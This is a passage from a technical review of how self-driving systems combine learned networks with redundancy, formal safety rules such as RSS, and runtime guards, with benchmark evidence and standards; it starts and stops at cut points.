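The network also outputs control commands directly from the images. Shashua and Shalev-Shwartz call this acceptable for a "low MTBF redundant component", meaning one that the car can use alongside others but does not depend on.

Mobileye also uses learning for planning. It trains its driving policy by self-play in a simulation where cars, buses and pedestrians with many different habits move over real road maps, which the company calls Artificial Community Intelligence. In *Mobileye Develops a "Social Intelligence" Layer for Autonomous Driving Systems*, Schwiger (2026) reports Shashua's explanation that planning needs more data than perception because each action changes what other people do. Shashua said the simulation can produce a billion training hours overnight. At that rate, a failure that occurs once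 in 10 million hours would appear about 100 times a night, if the simulated road users behave in the way that causes it. The simulation is fast because it uses sensing states instead of images, but this means perception errors have to be found in other tests.

In January 2026, Shashua also described a slower reasoning layer. A fast layer steers, brakes and applies the formal safety rules many times a second. The slow layer uses a vision-language model to interpret unusual scenes. If a police officer is blocking a lane, the fast layer avoids hitting the officer, and the slow layer recognizes an instruction to wait or go another way. The slow layer can only change the planner's priorities, for example so that the car yields or does not overtake. It cannot steer or draw a path. Shashua said it could run in the cloud.

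Mobileye's claim that the slow layer's decisions do not affect safety is too strong. A car that misunderstands the officer may drive onto a closed road where firefighters are working. RSS would still make it brake for each person it detects, but the car would be in a more dangerous place than it needed to be. The separation does protect against the narrower danger of a language model's mistake directly causing a swerve.

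### How far the positions have converged

Waymo's cars have a similar pair of fast and slow components. Understanding AI suspects that the differences between the companies are smaller than any of them admits, and that Tesla and Wayve play down the modular parts of their systems because investors like a simple story. Mobileye also has an incentive to make its rivals' systems sound more purely end-to-end than they are.

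Everyone now uses large networks for perception and planning, selects training data carefully and relies heavily on simulation. Kendall agrees that more data alone will not make a car safe. Mobileye itself describes compound AI as a blend of end-to-end learning and purpose-built algorithms. The 2023 argument against a single network with no other code therefore has few opponents left, at least among companies that have described their systems in detail.

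Two differences remain. Mobileye insists on a sensing state that the car actually uses to drive, which Tesla rejects. Mobileye also lets a written safety specification, RSS, override the planner, and neither Tesla nor Wayve has publicly described anything similar. Mobileye's move to a learned planner makes RSS more important to its case. A planner trained by self-play is no easier for a regulator to interpret than one trained on human driving, so the transparency that Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua demanded now depends mostly on RSS and the sensing state.

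Mobileye's evidence that compound AI can work on the road comes mainly from Waymo, which it cited in 2024 as proof that an engineered system's bias can be small enough. Waymo's Dmitri Dolgov partly supports this. He told Understanding AI that a single large model makes it easy to get started but is "wildly inadequate" for full autonomy at scale. However, Waymo's planner is also learned, and Waymo's success does not show that Mobileye's own interfaces are good enough. In January 2026, Mobileye expected its partner MOIA, part of Volkswagen, to remove the safety drivers from its robotaxis that year. At the end of October, Shashua was still calling driverless performance "a critical milestone", as Globes reported in *Mobileye falls despite beating analysts on Q3* (2026).

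## Redundancy as a route to very rare failures

Written safety rules are of little use to a car that fails to detect what is ahead. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues therefore allowed only one accident per billion hours of driving from sensing mistakes and other faults outside the planner. An American driver spends fewer than 300 hours a year driving, so at that rate a person would drive for about 3.3 million years, on average, before having one such accident. The researchers thought it would be very hard to build a single perception system that good, and proposed combining several independent ones.

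Many perception mistakes are harmless. Weast's example is an object 50 metres off the side of the road, which the car can overlook without driving differently. Two kinds of mistake matter. In a miss, the system treats a dangerous situation as safe, usually because it failed to detect something. In a false alarm, it treats a safe situation as dangerous, usually because it detected something that isn't there. A car that brakes hard at high speed for a false alarm may be hit from behind. Weast considers false alarms merely uncomfortable as long as other drivers keep a safe distance, but many drivers in the Los Angeles recordings did not.

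### A vote among three subsystems

Suppose that a camera, a radar and a lidar subsystem each judge whether the situation is dangerous, and the car follows the majority. It then misses a danger only if at least two subsystems miss it. How often that happens depends on how closely their failures are related, which Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues express with a number c:

P(both miss) ≤ c · P(first misses) · P(second misses)

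If the failures are independent, c is 1. A larger c allows them to coincide more often. When each subsystem misses with probability at most p, any given pair fails together with probability at most c·p². There are three possible pairs, so

P(majority misses) ≤ 3·c·p²

The same bound applies to false alarms, which makes 6·c·p² for both kinds of mistake together.

If each subsystem misses a danger once in 100,000 hours, p is 10⁻⁵ per hour. With c = 1, the majority misses at most 3 × 10⁻¹⁰ per hour, which is within the target of 10⁻⁹. With c = 100, the bound is 3 × 10⁻⁸, which is 30 times the target but still more than 300 times lower than the rate for one subsystem.

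Other ways of combining subsystems reduce one kind of mistake but increase the other. The table assumes independent failures and a rate of 10⁻⁵ per hour for each kind of mistake.

| When the car brakes | Misses per hour | False alarms per hour |
|---|---|---|
| One subsystem detects danger (no redundancy) | 10⁻⁵ | 10⁻⁵ |
| Either of two detects danger | 10⁻¹⁰ | 2 × 10⁻⁵ |
| Both of two detect danger | 2 × 10⁻⁵ | 10⁻¹⁰ |
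| Two of three detect danger | 3 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 3 × 10⁻¹⁰ |

Weast describes a car with two channels, one using cameras and the other radar and lidar, and multiplies their failure rates. Multiplying is correct for misses if the car brakes whenever either channel detects danger, but such a car has twice as many false alarms as one with a single channel.

The vote also greatly reduces the testing time needed. Engineers would need about 10⁹ hours to demonstrate a failure rate of 10⁻⁹ directly, by the same reasoning as in Lemma 1. With the bound, they can test each subsystem separately for about 10⁵ hours. They can also reuse the same recordings after a software update.

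The required reliability of each subsystem follows from the bound. For a target of T hours between misses, each must go √(3cT) hours between its own:

| Target for the whole car | Each subsystem, c = 1 | Each subsystem, c = 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 50,000 hours, the usual human figure | 390 hours | 3,900 hours |
| 10 million hours, Mobileye's figure for carmakers | 5,500 hours | 55,000 hours |
| 1 billion hours, the 2017 target | 55,000 hours | 550,000 hours |

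(For 95 per cent confidence, engineers need about three times as many hours without a miss.)

BMW used similar reasoning for its first Level 3 system, which drives in motorway traffic jams at up to 60 km/h. In *Safety Integrity Framework for Automated Driving*, Werling, Faller and colleagues (2025) give an illustrative example in which three sensors encounter 1,000 pedestrians and miss none, one and two of them. After allowing for the small sample, they estimate that a majority vote among the sensors would miss about 1.1 pedestrians in 100,000. Testing the system as a whole would take about 100,000 encounters to reach the same estimate, 100 times as many. They assume as a first step that the sensors fail independently, and their full method analyses dependence separately.

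### Primary, guardian and fallback

A majority vote works for yes-or-no questions such as whether to brake, but if three systems place the lane in three different positions, there may be no majority. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues use the example of a car travelling at 30 m/s towards a stopped vehicle 150 metres ahead to show why the lane matters. If the vehicle is in the car's lane, the car must immediately brake at 3 m/s² or more. If the vehicle is at the side of the road, the car need not brake hard. The two positions could be only 5 metres apart, about 3 per cent of the distance to the vehicle.

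Mobileye's 2024 paper *A Safety Architecture for Self-Driving Systems* addresses this with three components. As Mobileye describes them, the primary system proposes an answer, such as a path or the position of the lane, and the fallback system works out its own. The guardian only judges whether the primary's answer is valid. The car uses the primary's answer if the guardian accepts it and the fallback's answer otherwise.

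For a yes-or-no question, this is the same as a majority vote. Suppose the camera is the primary, the radar the guardian and the lidar the fallback. If the camera and radar agree, the car follows them. If they disagree, it follows the lidar, which must agree with one of them.

Shashua and Shalev-Shwartz present a theorem that the design keeps the majority vote's main advantage for other questions too. If each component fails independently with a small probability ε, the probability of a wrong result is on the order of ε². The car can use a wrong answer in only three ways:

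- The primary is wrong and the guardian accepts its answer.
- The primary is wrong and the guardian rejects its answer, but the fallback is wrong too.
- The primary is right, but the guardian rejects its answer and the fallback is wrong.

Each case requires two components to fail, so the bound is again 3·c·p².

In Mobileye's design, the guardian does not check the fallback. TrustMotion's *E/E Architectures on the Way to Level 4* describes a similar architecture that the computer scientist Hermann Kopetz proposed in 2020. In his version, a monitor checks the outputs of both the main system and the fallback, and a separate decision system chooses between them. The supplier TTTech Auto simulated every combination of faults in its model of this design and found it safe. This is good evidence about the design's logic, but it does not show that the real components fail independently.

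Always switching to the fallback after a rejection can also be a mistake, because the fallback's plan may be worse than the rejected one. Hanselaar and colleagues acknowledge a similar limitation in their Safety Shell, which cannot choose a plan less dangerous than the fallback when every available plan is about to become dangerous. Even so, their version with three driving systems was safer in tests than all the two-system designs.

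The software that switches between systems can also fail. If it makes a dangerous choice once in 10 million hours, the car cannot reach a billion hours between failures, however good its subsystems are. *Contingency Planning for Safety-Critical Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) warns that research on safety algorithms tends to neglect switching failures, and that redundant equipment adds cost and weight.

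### Reasonable and unreasonable risk

According to AEE Mobility's *New safety architecture for autonomous driving*, the 2024 paper requires that the average time between failures be at least as long as for human drivers and that the system not take unreasonable risks. The company that provides the system must disclose where it draws the line between reasonable and unreasonable risks.

The first requirement is much weaker than the 2017 target of driving a thousand times more safely than humans. The second covers flaws that have little effect on the average accident rate. Suppose a car never recognizes an overturned lorry, meets one every 10 million hours and crashes each time. These crashes would add only half a per cent of the human accident rate, so the car could easily meet the first requirement. But a company that knew this scene always caused a crash and didn't fix the flaw could hardly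 call the risk reasonable.

Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua say that defining the boundary rigorously is one of the difficult parts. The RSS parameters largely define it for planning, but RSS has no comparable parameter for how often a car may fail to detect a lorry. Mobileye also wants regulators to decide how much risk is reasonable, whereas this requirement relies on disclosure by the provider, which at least gives regulators something specific to object to.

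### Correlated failures

A value of 100 for c is a demanding standard, although it sounds like a generous allowance for dependence. With p = 10⁻⁵, it means that the radar misses at most 1 in 1,000 of the dangers that the camera misses. If the radar misses 1 per cent of them, c is 1,000 and the bound rises to 3 × 10⁻⁷.

Bad weather alone could make c this large. Suppose each subsystem still averages one miss in 100,000 hours, but all the misses occur in the 1 per cent of hours with heavy fog or snow. During those hours, each subsystem fails at a rate of 10⁻³ per hour. Even if the failures are independent within those hours, a given pair fails together with probability 0.01 × (10⁻³)² = 10⁻⁸ per hour overall. That is 100 times the probability for fully independent subsystems, so c is 100.

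Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues argue that different sensors make different mistakes. Radar works well in bad weather but can respond to irrelevant metal objects, which are unlikely to confuse a camera. Fog affects both cameras and lidar, but the researchers expect the camera to miss objects and the lidar to report ghost objects caused by reflections from particles in the air. They add that these ghosts would make the car drive slowly, so an unnecessary stop would be less dangerous.

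This is a reasonable argument that c is much smaller than it would be for three identical cameras. But fog also weakens the returning laser pulse, so lidar can miss objects too, and the paper does not measure c. MacSurfer's 2018 article *Intel's Mobileye wants to dominate driverless cars* quotes the safety researcher Philip Koopman, who found it hard to believe that the failures would be as independent as the paper assumed and wanted somebody to demonstrate that independence in practice.

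Engineers would need about 3,000 dangers that the camera missed and the radar detected to show with 95 per cent confidence that c is no more than 100. At one camera miss per 100,000 hours, collecting them would take 300 million hours of driving. Staged tests with fog, glare or strange objects are quicker, but they cover only the causes of failure that engineers think of. The calculation therefore reduces testing by the full factor of 10,000 only if engineers accept independence largely on physical grounds.

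Software engineers tested a similar assumption in the 1980s. In N-version programming, several teams write the same program separately and the computer takes a majority vote of the results. The method depends on the programs failing independently. For *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, Knight and Leveson had programmers at two universities write 27 versions from one specification. Each version was extremely reliable, but several failed on the same input substantially more often than independence would predict. *Analysis of faults in an N-version software experiment* reports that some programmers had made equivalent mistakes. Supporters of the method criticized the experiment, and Knight and Leveson published a reply accusing them of describing it inaccurately.

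The result is a reason to doubt that redundant systems fail independently, but it does not give a value of c for cars, because Knight and Leveson's programs all received the same input, while a camera and a radar make different physical measurements. The experiment is more relevant to redundancy within one type of sensor. For example, Mobileye detects vehicles from camera images both by recognizing their appearance and by comparing views from several cameras. Using both methods can protect against a weakness in one algorithm, but heavy rain can degrade the images both use.

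Learned subsystems can also share gaps in their training data. If overturned lorries are missing from the recordings used to train both the camera and the lidar networks, both may fail to recognize one. Both networks could also learn the same labeling errors if one program labels their data. In the Fail2Drive tests, four models all failed at the wall, even though one of them had lidar, so a majority vote among them would not have helped. These were whole driving systems in a simulator rather than separate perception channels, but the independence assumption implies that such shared failures are extremely rare.

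Engineers can reduce this dependence by including a channel that does not use machine learning. *Connected Dependability Cage* (2026) proposes a vote among learned perception models, with simpler hand-written algorithms as a fallback for scenes missing from the training data. A program that stops the car for any large solid object in its path does not have to classify the object as a lorry. It may also stop for harmless things, so engineers would have to limit its false alarms.

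### The case for cameras alone

Tesla relies on cameras, without separate radar or lidar channels. People drive mainly by sight, so camera images should contain enough information to drive at least as well as a person. Cameras are also cheap enough to fit to every car, which supplies more training data. Extra sensors create disagreements that software has to resolve. The industry analyst Sam Abuelsamid made a similar point about Mobileye's plan in the 2018 article, arguing that combining systems multiplies the ways they can fail and that the additional code can contain bugs.

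Mobileye shares part of this view. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues chose cameras as the main sensor for their price, high resolution, and detail about lane markings and pedestrians' intentions. The company also tested camera-only cars in Jerusalem in 2018. But Mobileye wanted to combine the camera system with a second one using radar and lidar. Its *Autonomous-Vehicle Safety Demands True Redundancy* (2020) describes them as two completely separate self-driving systems.

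The radar and lidar system cannot back up everything the camera system does. During a demonstration for Israeli television, one of the Jerusalem cars drove through a red light. Radar and lidar measure distance and movement but cannot tell red from green, so a second system using them could not have corrected a camera that misread the light. It could still have detected crossing traffic at a busy junction.

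Cameras have difficulty estimating distance and work less well in low sun and bad weather. A camera-only car can slow down or stop when it cannot see, but only if it detects that its view is poor. Human drivers also cope with these conditions and are sometimes drunk or distracted, so cameras alone could plausibly be enough to beat the human average. It is much harder to show that they can reach 10 million hours between failures, because glare or heavy rain can affect every camera at once.

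### Redundancy within one network

An end-to-end network can use several types of sensor, and in principle it could learn to rely on whichever ones are working. Shashua and Shalev-Shwartz doubt that ordinary training will teach it to do this well. They give a mathematical example in which the network must find the correct answer, +1 or −1, from three sensors. Each sensor independently gives a wrong reading with probability ε. Two sensors, representing radar and lidar, give their readings directly. The third, representing the camera, gives three numbers whose product is the reading, so the network takes longer to learn to use it.

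If engineers train a separate network for each of the three sensors, each with error rate ε, and take a majority vote, the error is about 3ε². If they train one network on all the sensors, it quickly learns to use the two easy ones and gets nearly every example right. After that, it learns to use the camera only from the rare examples in which the other two fail. According to the theorem, the single network's error stays at ε for about 1/ε times as long as a network would take to learn from the camera alone. If ε is one in 1,000, the separate networks make about three errors per million examples, while the single network makes 1,000 per million until it has trained roughly 1,000 times as long as the camera network needed.

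The difficulty is real, but Shashua and Shalev-Shwartz designed the example to show it. They also assume that engineers simply feed all the sensor data into one network. Engineers could instead hide the radar and lidar data in some training examples to force the network to learn from the camera. *Adversarial Robustness of Camera-Radar Sensor Fusion for Autonomous Driving* (2026) proposes keeping camera-only, radar-led and combined pathways within one system, with a learned module that gives more weight to whichever pathway seems reliable, though that module would be a shared point of failure.

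One network could therefore contain a lot of useful redundancy, but engineers could not apply the 3·c·p² bound to it, because the bound requires separate subsystems and a known rule for combining them. They could test the network with only camera data and then with only radar data, but nothing guarantees that it will act like a majority vote when it receives both, so they would have to measure the failure rate of the complete system. The same applies to the output of Waymo's learned encoder, even though the company's cars carry cameras, lidar and radar.

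## Formal rules as a check on a learned driver

Engineers can also leave a learned driver unchanged and check its output with a runtime guard, a program between the network and the car's controls. The guard compares each command or planned path with written rules and replaces any that break them. Waymo and Nvidia describe checks of this general kind but not how often the checks intervene, so the detailed evidence comes from research systems and is mostly benchmark results. Guan and colleagues note that formal guarantees for end-to-end planners are much less developed.

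### How the 2026 guard corrects a command

In August 2026, Patiño Idarraga and colleagues published a guard with five hand-written rules and tested it on TransFuser v6. They did not retrain the network. Each time it issues a command, the guard first collects four signals that the driving system already produces: the detected objects, a map of the scene from above, the radar returns and the planned path. It then applies its rules:

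1. Do not hit anything on the planned path.
2. Keep to the speed limit.
3. Stop for red lights.
4. Give way to pedestrians who are in the crossing area ahead or about to enter it.
5. Do not steer so sharply for the current speed that the car loses grip.

The guard represents each command as two numbers, one for steering and one for speed control. The speed number runs from −1 (full braking) to 1 (full throttle). The first four rules each cap the speed number, and the fifth limits the steering.

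The collision rule considers only obstacles within a corridor around the planned path, so the car does not brake for vehicles parked at the kerb. If the network is clearly planning to go around something, the guard narrows the corridor to let the car pass. The guard computes one limit from the network's camera detections, with radar supplying the obstacles' speed, and another from radar alone, which counts any solid object even if the network has not recognized it. It applies the stricter limit.

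For an obstacle moving in the same direction, the required gap is the RSS distance without the allowance for accelerating during the response time. The guard partly makes up for this omission by blocking the throttle when an obstacle on the path is not clearly pulling away.

The guard converts distances into command limits by calculating the highest speed from which the car could still stop in time. Suppose a red light's stop line is 20 metres away and the assumed braking rate is 4 m/s². The highest safe speed is then √(2·4·20), or 12.6 m/s. A car doing 15 m/s is 2.4 m/s too fast. The guard divides this excess by a scaling speed, say 5 m/s, and sets the limit at about −0.5, which is half of full braking.

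Finally, the guard picks the allowed command closest to the one the network requested. If the network requested throttle, the car instead brakes at −0.5 and the steering stays the same. If the network requested braking at −0.7, nothing changes. Each rule limits only one of the two numbers, so the guard just moves any number outside its limit back to that limit. Engineers can trace any correction to the rule that caused it.

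The guard's collision rule borrows from RSS, but the RSS proof does not cover the guard. In the example, a car doing exactly 12.6 m/s gets an acceleration limit of zero, so it may coast, even though it would have to brake at 4 m/s² immediately to stop at the line. The guard increases the braking only as the car exceeds the safe speed, so it relies on a buffer before the line. The red-light rule is also weaker when the perception software is unsure of the light's colour. These are sensible engineering choices, but a proof would have to account for them.

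### Fewer collisions and slower driving

Patiño Idarraga and colleagues tested the guard on Fail2Drive, the simulator benchmark that pairs familiar hazards with altered versions. They ran the 100 routes in each half three times with different random seeds.

| | Familiar, no guard | Familiar, with guard | Unfamiliar, no guard | Unfamiliar, with guard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Driving score | 90.2 | 86.7 | 79.5 | 80.0 |
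| Success rate | 93.3% | 92.3% | 70.7% | 81.3% |
| Combined score (harmonic mean) | 91.7 | 89.4 | 74.8 | 80.6 |

With the guard, the share of routes with a pedestrian collision fell from 6.3 to 3.0 per cent. The share with a fixed-object collision fell from 15.0 to 7.7 per cent, and the share with a vehicle collision fell from 4.7 to 3.3 per cent. The guard also stopped the car in front of the wall in Fail2Drive that has a road painted on it.

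Over 300 runs, the figures work out to about 19 pedestrian collisions without the guard and 9 with it, and about 14 vehicle collisions without it and 10 with it. The difference in vehicle collisions could easily be chance. The comparison is also flawed because the figures without the guard come from the benchmark's public leaderboard, while Patiño Idarraga and colleagues ran the guarded version themselves. Both used the same network weights, but some of the difference could come from the separate runs. That probably doesn't explain an increase of more than 10 points in the success rate.

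The guard made the car slower. The share of routes penalised for driving too slowly rose from 72 to 92 per cent, and timeouts rose by 5 to 8 percentage points. On familiar routes, the combined score fell by 2.5 per cent. Patiño Idarraga and colleagues describe the guard as inactive when the network is right, but the lower score shows that it sometimes intervenes unnecessarily. On Bench2Drive, the success rate fell from 99.0 to 94.8 per cent, which means that failures rose from about 2 to 11 of the 220 routes.

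Whether the guard is worthwhile therefore depends on how often a car meets unfamiliar hazards. Based on the Fail2Drive figures, the guard improves the overall success rate if more than about 9 per cent of hazards are unfamiliar. If the loss on familiar hazards is as large as on Bench2Drive, the threshold is 28 per cent. Both thresholds are too high, because the success rate counts a timeout as equal to a collision with a pedestrian. Patiño Idarraga and colleagues reasonably want benchmarks to distinguish a cautious stop from a crash, although unnecessary stops can also be dangerous on a real road.

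A guard can slow the car less if it becomes stricter only when the network's confidence is low. *Confidence-Modulated Safety Filtering for End-to-End Policies* (2026) tested this with small race cars. In conditions the system was designed for, the cars matched the lap times of the most permissive fixed guard, and outside those conditions they were as safe as with the strictest. The results are preliminary, and the method works only if the network's confidence drops when it is likely to be wrong. If the network mistook a painted wall for open road with high confidence, the guard would stay permissive.

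### What the car does after a veto

A guard that only limits commands cannot find another path. When TransFuser v6 planned a path into the oncoming lane, the guard stopped the car, which then waited until it ran out of time. Other research systems give the car more options.

*SafetyNet* (Vitelli, Chang and colleagues, 2021) described an early version built at Toyota's Woven Planet. Its planner learned from 300 hours of human driving. A separate perception system gave the planner a list of road users and a detailed map, so it was not end-to-end from sensors. A rule-based layer checked whether each planned path was physically possible, obeyed traffic rules and stayed clear of other road users' predicted positions. If the path failed, the layer generated alternatives along the lane, such as holding speed, keeping a distance or making an emergency stop. The car then took the acceptable alternative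 closest to the original plan.

In simulation, the layer reduced collisions by 95 per cent, from 91.5 to 4.6 per 1,000 miles. Uncomfortable braking fell by 92 per cent, so the rules did not simply replace crashes with hard stops. Passive driving, in which the car was much slower than the human driver and had fallen behind, became 29.5 per cent more common. The collision rate with the layer stayed close to zero even when the planner had trained on less than 50 hours of driving. But 4.6 collisions per 1,000 miles is still one every 217 miles, which is too many to support Vitelli and colleagues' conclusion that engineers can safely deploy even immature planners behind such a layer. The simulation also replayed recorded perception results, so it did not test what happens when a change in the car's position causes new perception errors.

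Wang, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *ARGUS*, went further and added a rule-based driver to the guard. Argus predicts the next three seconds and checks for collisions, missed stop signals and stalling. If most of its recent checks find a problem, the rule-based driver takes over, plans a path around obstacles and sets the speed with the intelligent driver model. The network regains control after a run of checks with no hazard. In tests with UniAD and two other networks, Argus reduced stalling on Bench2Drive by 75 per cent, so a guard that can plan can get a stuck car moving again.

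Argus's reported 150 per cent improvement in driving score is the average of a 54 per cent gain on Bench2Drive and a 247 per cent gain on a set of long routes. On the long routes, the networks scored less than 1 out of 100 without Argus and about 2 with it, and no version completed any route successfully. The 64 per cent figure for violations prevented is also an average, taken over collisions, missed stop signals and stalling. Collisions alone fell by 51 per cent on Bench2Drive.

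Argus also intervenes too often. By the researchers' measure, 36 per cent of its takeovers were unnecessary, and it missed about 6 per cent of the violations it should have prevented. Giving it the exact positions of everything in the simulator reduced the share of unnecessary takeovers only to 31 per cent, so most of them come from its predictions and rules.

*DriveSafer* (Sural and Rajkumar, 2026) builds safety into both training and the choice of path. Training penalizes the network for leaving the road, coming too close to other road users or moving jerkily. During driving, the system generates variations of the network's first-choice path with slightly different headings, speeds and sideways positions. It adds the network's second and third choices, scores all the candidates using a map and the predicted movements of other road users, and follows the safest one.

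On NAVSIM's 12,146 scenes, DriveSafer reduced the number of plans with a score of zero from 653 to 340. Plans that left the drivable area fell from 448 to 154, which accounts for almost all of the improvement. The remaining zero scores, which include collisions, fell only from 205 to 186. The system compares paths with a map, which shows the edge of the road but not where a cyclist will be in three seconds. DriveSafer also has no veto, so if every candidate path is dangerous, the car follows the least dangerous one. Its designers therefore cannot state a rule that the car will never break.

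A separate experiment suggests that adding a pass/fail test improves on such scoring alone. *Closed-Loop Refinement and Execution for Learned Driving Planners* (2026) describes a layer that adjusts a network's path using a score for closeness to others, and also rejects any path on which the car's outline would overlap another object's. The layer reduced collisions from 117 to 97 over 220 simulated routes. Removing the overlap test but keeping the score raised collisions on the first 36 routes from 10 to 17. The distance driven barely changed, so the test apparently did little to limit progress, though these numbers are small.

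A guard can also give the planner enough warning to find another path itself. In *Synergistic Simplex* (2026), a safety layer sent its verified obstacles to the planner. In one simulator, the planner sometimes changed lanes in time and completed 29 of 39 runs. In another, where the planner reacted late or not at all, every run ended early.

### When the guard and the network miss the same thing

A guard can correct a bad decision about an obstacle only if its inputs contain some evidence of the obstacle. A distance rule would have helped TransFuser++ with the blocking vehicle that it detected but did not brake for. In other scenes, Gerstenecker and colleagues found that the network failed to detect a large obstacle that was clearly visible in the lidar data. A guard that used only the network's detections would have let the car drive on.

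Unfamiliar objects make this more likely. TransFuser++ and another model, HiP-AD, detected deer and zebras more reliably than pigs and crocodiles, apparently because long-legged animals look more like pedestrians. If the network does not detect a pig, the rule about pedestrians is never applied to it.

The 2026 guard avoids part of this problem by checking for solid objects directly with radar. But it searches for obstacles only near the network's planned path, and it relies entirely on the network's map and detections for traffic lights. If the network misses a red light, the car can run it without the guard detecting a violation. Patiño Idarraga and colleagues accept that their guarantee holds only when perception reports the hazard correctly.

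The Argus experiments show how much perception errors can matter. Argus perceives its surroundings with a separate network, but that network uses camera images, as the driving network does. Argus reduced missed stop signals on Bench2Drive by 51 per cent with this network, and eliminated them when given exact positions from the simulator. The exact positions helped much less with collisions, raising the reduction only from 51 to 57 per cent.

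That second result appears to conflict with Argus's formal guarantee that the car stays safe if perception and the model of its motion are accurate. Even with exact positions, UniAD with Argus had 3.9 collisions per kilometre on Bench2Drive, where hazards are concentrated. The guarantee covers running into the back of something ahead, but a car can also be hit from the side or meet a driver who doesn't behave as predicted. The rule-based driver's speed formula also uses a braking rate of 20 m/s², about twice what most cars are built for.

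Perception errors may be a smaller part of the problem for a car with very good sensors. *Stochastic Modeling of Road Hazards on Intersections and their Effect on Safety* (2025) calculates accident risk from assumed failure rates for perception and planning. In its model, perception seldom fails, so the failure rate of the planner, including any safety monitor, has the largest effect on risk. If that is right, a safety monitor addresses the bigger risk even when it relies on the network's perception. However, this conclusion depends on the assumed rates and is less likely to hold for kinds of objects missing from the training data.

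Distance rules also miss semantic errors. *Causal Scene Narration* (2026) points out that RSS and similar checks work with positions and speeds, so they are not designed to detect when a vision-language model has misread a direction or described something that isn't there. For example, a car can turn left when its route goes right and still keep a safe distance from everyone.

*Perception Simplex* (Bansal, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proposed giving the safety layer its own perception for cases where the main system fails to detect an obstacle. However, a safety layer with simple perception tends to brake for things that are not in the way. *Synergistic Simplex* reduced this problem by letting the safety layer use the learned system's lane information under certain conditions. The car then often released the throttle instead of making an emergency stop, but the safety layer again relied partly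 on the learned system.

### Certified control: evidence from the driver

In *Certified Control*, Jackson, Richmond and colleagues (2021) explain why this compromise is hard to avoid. They want a guard to be simple enough to verify mathematically, to intervene only when necessary, and to prevent collisions across a wide range of normal conditions. Meeting the last two goals requires sophisticated perception, which nobody can currently verify. Emergency braking is simple but may act too late. RSS can do well on those two goals, but they consider it unlikely to be verifiable because it depends on the car's full perception system.

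One approach, developed at MIT with the Toyota Research Institute, requires the driving software to justify its actions. To continue along the lane, the software must submit a certificate containing the proposed action and sensor readings selected to show that the action is safe. A small program checks the certificate and blocks the action if the evidence is inadequate. This works because checking an answer is often much easier than finding it. The sensors sign their readings cryptographically, so the driving software can choose which readings to submit but cannot invent any.

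In falling snow, for example, lidar pulses reflect off snowflakes, and a simple guard would either brake for them or ignore so many reflections that it could miss a motorcycle. In certified control, the driving software removes the reflections it attributes to snow and submits the rest to a checker as a certificate. Each remaining point is evidence that the line from the sensor to that point was clear. The checker confirms that every point is beyond the stopping distance, that the points cover the full width and height of the lane, and that there are no large gaps between them. If the software mistakes a fallen branch for snow, removing its reflections leaves a gap, and the checker rejects the certificate.

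The checker is 32 lines long, while the software that prepares the certificate is 2,162. Jackson and colleagues proved by hand that the checker's code meets its specification. They also used an automated solver to show, for up to 100 lidar points, that if the checker accepts a certificate, no obstacle larger than the permitted gaps lies within the stopping distance. In principle, the checker would make a lidar-equipped car stop before the painted wall. The wall would reflect the lidar pulses from too close, so no valid set of points could cover the lane, whatever the network had inferred from the picture.

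The guarantee is narrow, though. An earlier version, by Chow, Richmond and colleagues, also called *Certified Control*, gives an example of the permitted gaps. A setting that excludes obstacles 3.5 centimetres wide at 3.7 metres excludes only those at least 90 centimetres wide at 96 metres, the stopping distance from 70 mph, which rules out a car but not a motorcycle. The checker also cannot tell a paper bag from a rock, or show that a cyclist isn't about to enter an empty lane. Jackson and colleagues suggest adding RSS conditions to certificates for cases such as crossing traffic, but the checker would then need trustworthy evidence about speeds and right of way.

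Certificates are harder to design for things defined by convention, such as lane markings. Chow and colleagues built one that checks whether the proposed lane lines are parallel, the right distance apart and visible in the camera image. On recorded drives, it caught several mistakes by openpilot, an open-source driver-assistance system, but it also rejected correct lines when the paint had faded or queueing cars hid them. *Certified Control for Train Sign Classification* (2023) says it is uncertain whether the approach works for recognizing signs and objects, so certificates may not catch a missed red light.

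Certified control is also poorly suited to end-to-end driving. Jackson and colleagues assume that engineers can give a logical argument for why the main software's decisions are safe, and they regard a single network from sensors to controls as dangerous partly because engineers cannot give such an argument for it. Engineers could still add a separate program that selects lidar points along the network's planned path, and the checker would not need to know how the network chose that path. This would not work for a car with only cameras, since a pixel does not directly show that the space ahead is empty.

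### Simulators and real vehicles

Nearly all of these results come from simulators. Fail2Drive does not claim that its scores transfer to real roads, and considers success in the simulator necessary but not sufficient. Simulated radar and lidar data may also be cleaner than real data, which matters for a guard that brakes for any solid object.

The MIT team tested certified control on a one-tenth-scale car, using confetti as snow and plastic cables as branches. The checker accepted the certificate when the way was clear and rejected it when the software had filtered out the cables. This shows that the mechanism works on real sensor data, but gives little evidence of how often it would stop a full-sized car unnecessarily in a snowstorm.

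Vitelli and colleagues tested SafetyNet for more than 150 miles in central San Francisco traffic, with safety drivers on board. The car merged, yielded to pedestrians and edged around parked cars. The rule-based layer was in control for about 7.9 per cent of the driving time.

The road test was too short to confirm the 95 per cent reduction in collisions. At the simulated rate of 4.6 collisions per 1,000 miles, a car has about an even chance of driving 150 miles without one. To show with 95 per cent confidence that the rate on the road was no higher than in the simulation, the team would have needed to drive about 650 miles with no collisions and none prevented by a safety driver.

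## Safety models in standards and regulation

A company can choose whether to put a safety check on a learned driver unless a law or standard decides the matter. Mobileye hoped RSS would become such a standard. Weast, in *An Open, Transparent, technology neutral Industry-driven Approach to Safety*, presented it both as a check on an AI planner inside the car and as a benchmark that regulators could apply to any company's car. Regulators have mostly not adopted it. RSS became the basis of a voluntary Chinese standard and the starting point for an international one, but the binding rules governments have written since then rely mainly on audits, documents and tests.

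### The Chinese standard

Intel (2019) announced in January that China's ITS Industry Alliance had approved a proposal to base a standard for self-driving decisions on RSS. According to Mobileye, the resulting standard, 0116-2019, uses RSS to define the minimum safe distance, the dangerous situation and the proper response. No other standard seems to have come as close to adopting the model itself.

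Mobileye's fact sheet calls the alliance a standards body under China's transport ministry, which makes the standard sound more official than it is. *Chinese Automated Driving Standards* (2026), an online guide written with the help of language models, explains that industry alliances issue "group standards", which companies follow voluntarily unless a permit, contract or regulation makes them binding. The guide's selection of key group standards, current to 21 November 2026, omits 0116-2019. The selection is not exhaustive, but the omission suggests the standard has had little influence on how China now approves cars.

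### What IEEE 2846 took from RSS

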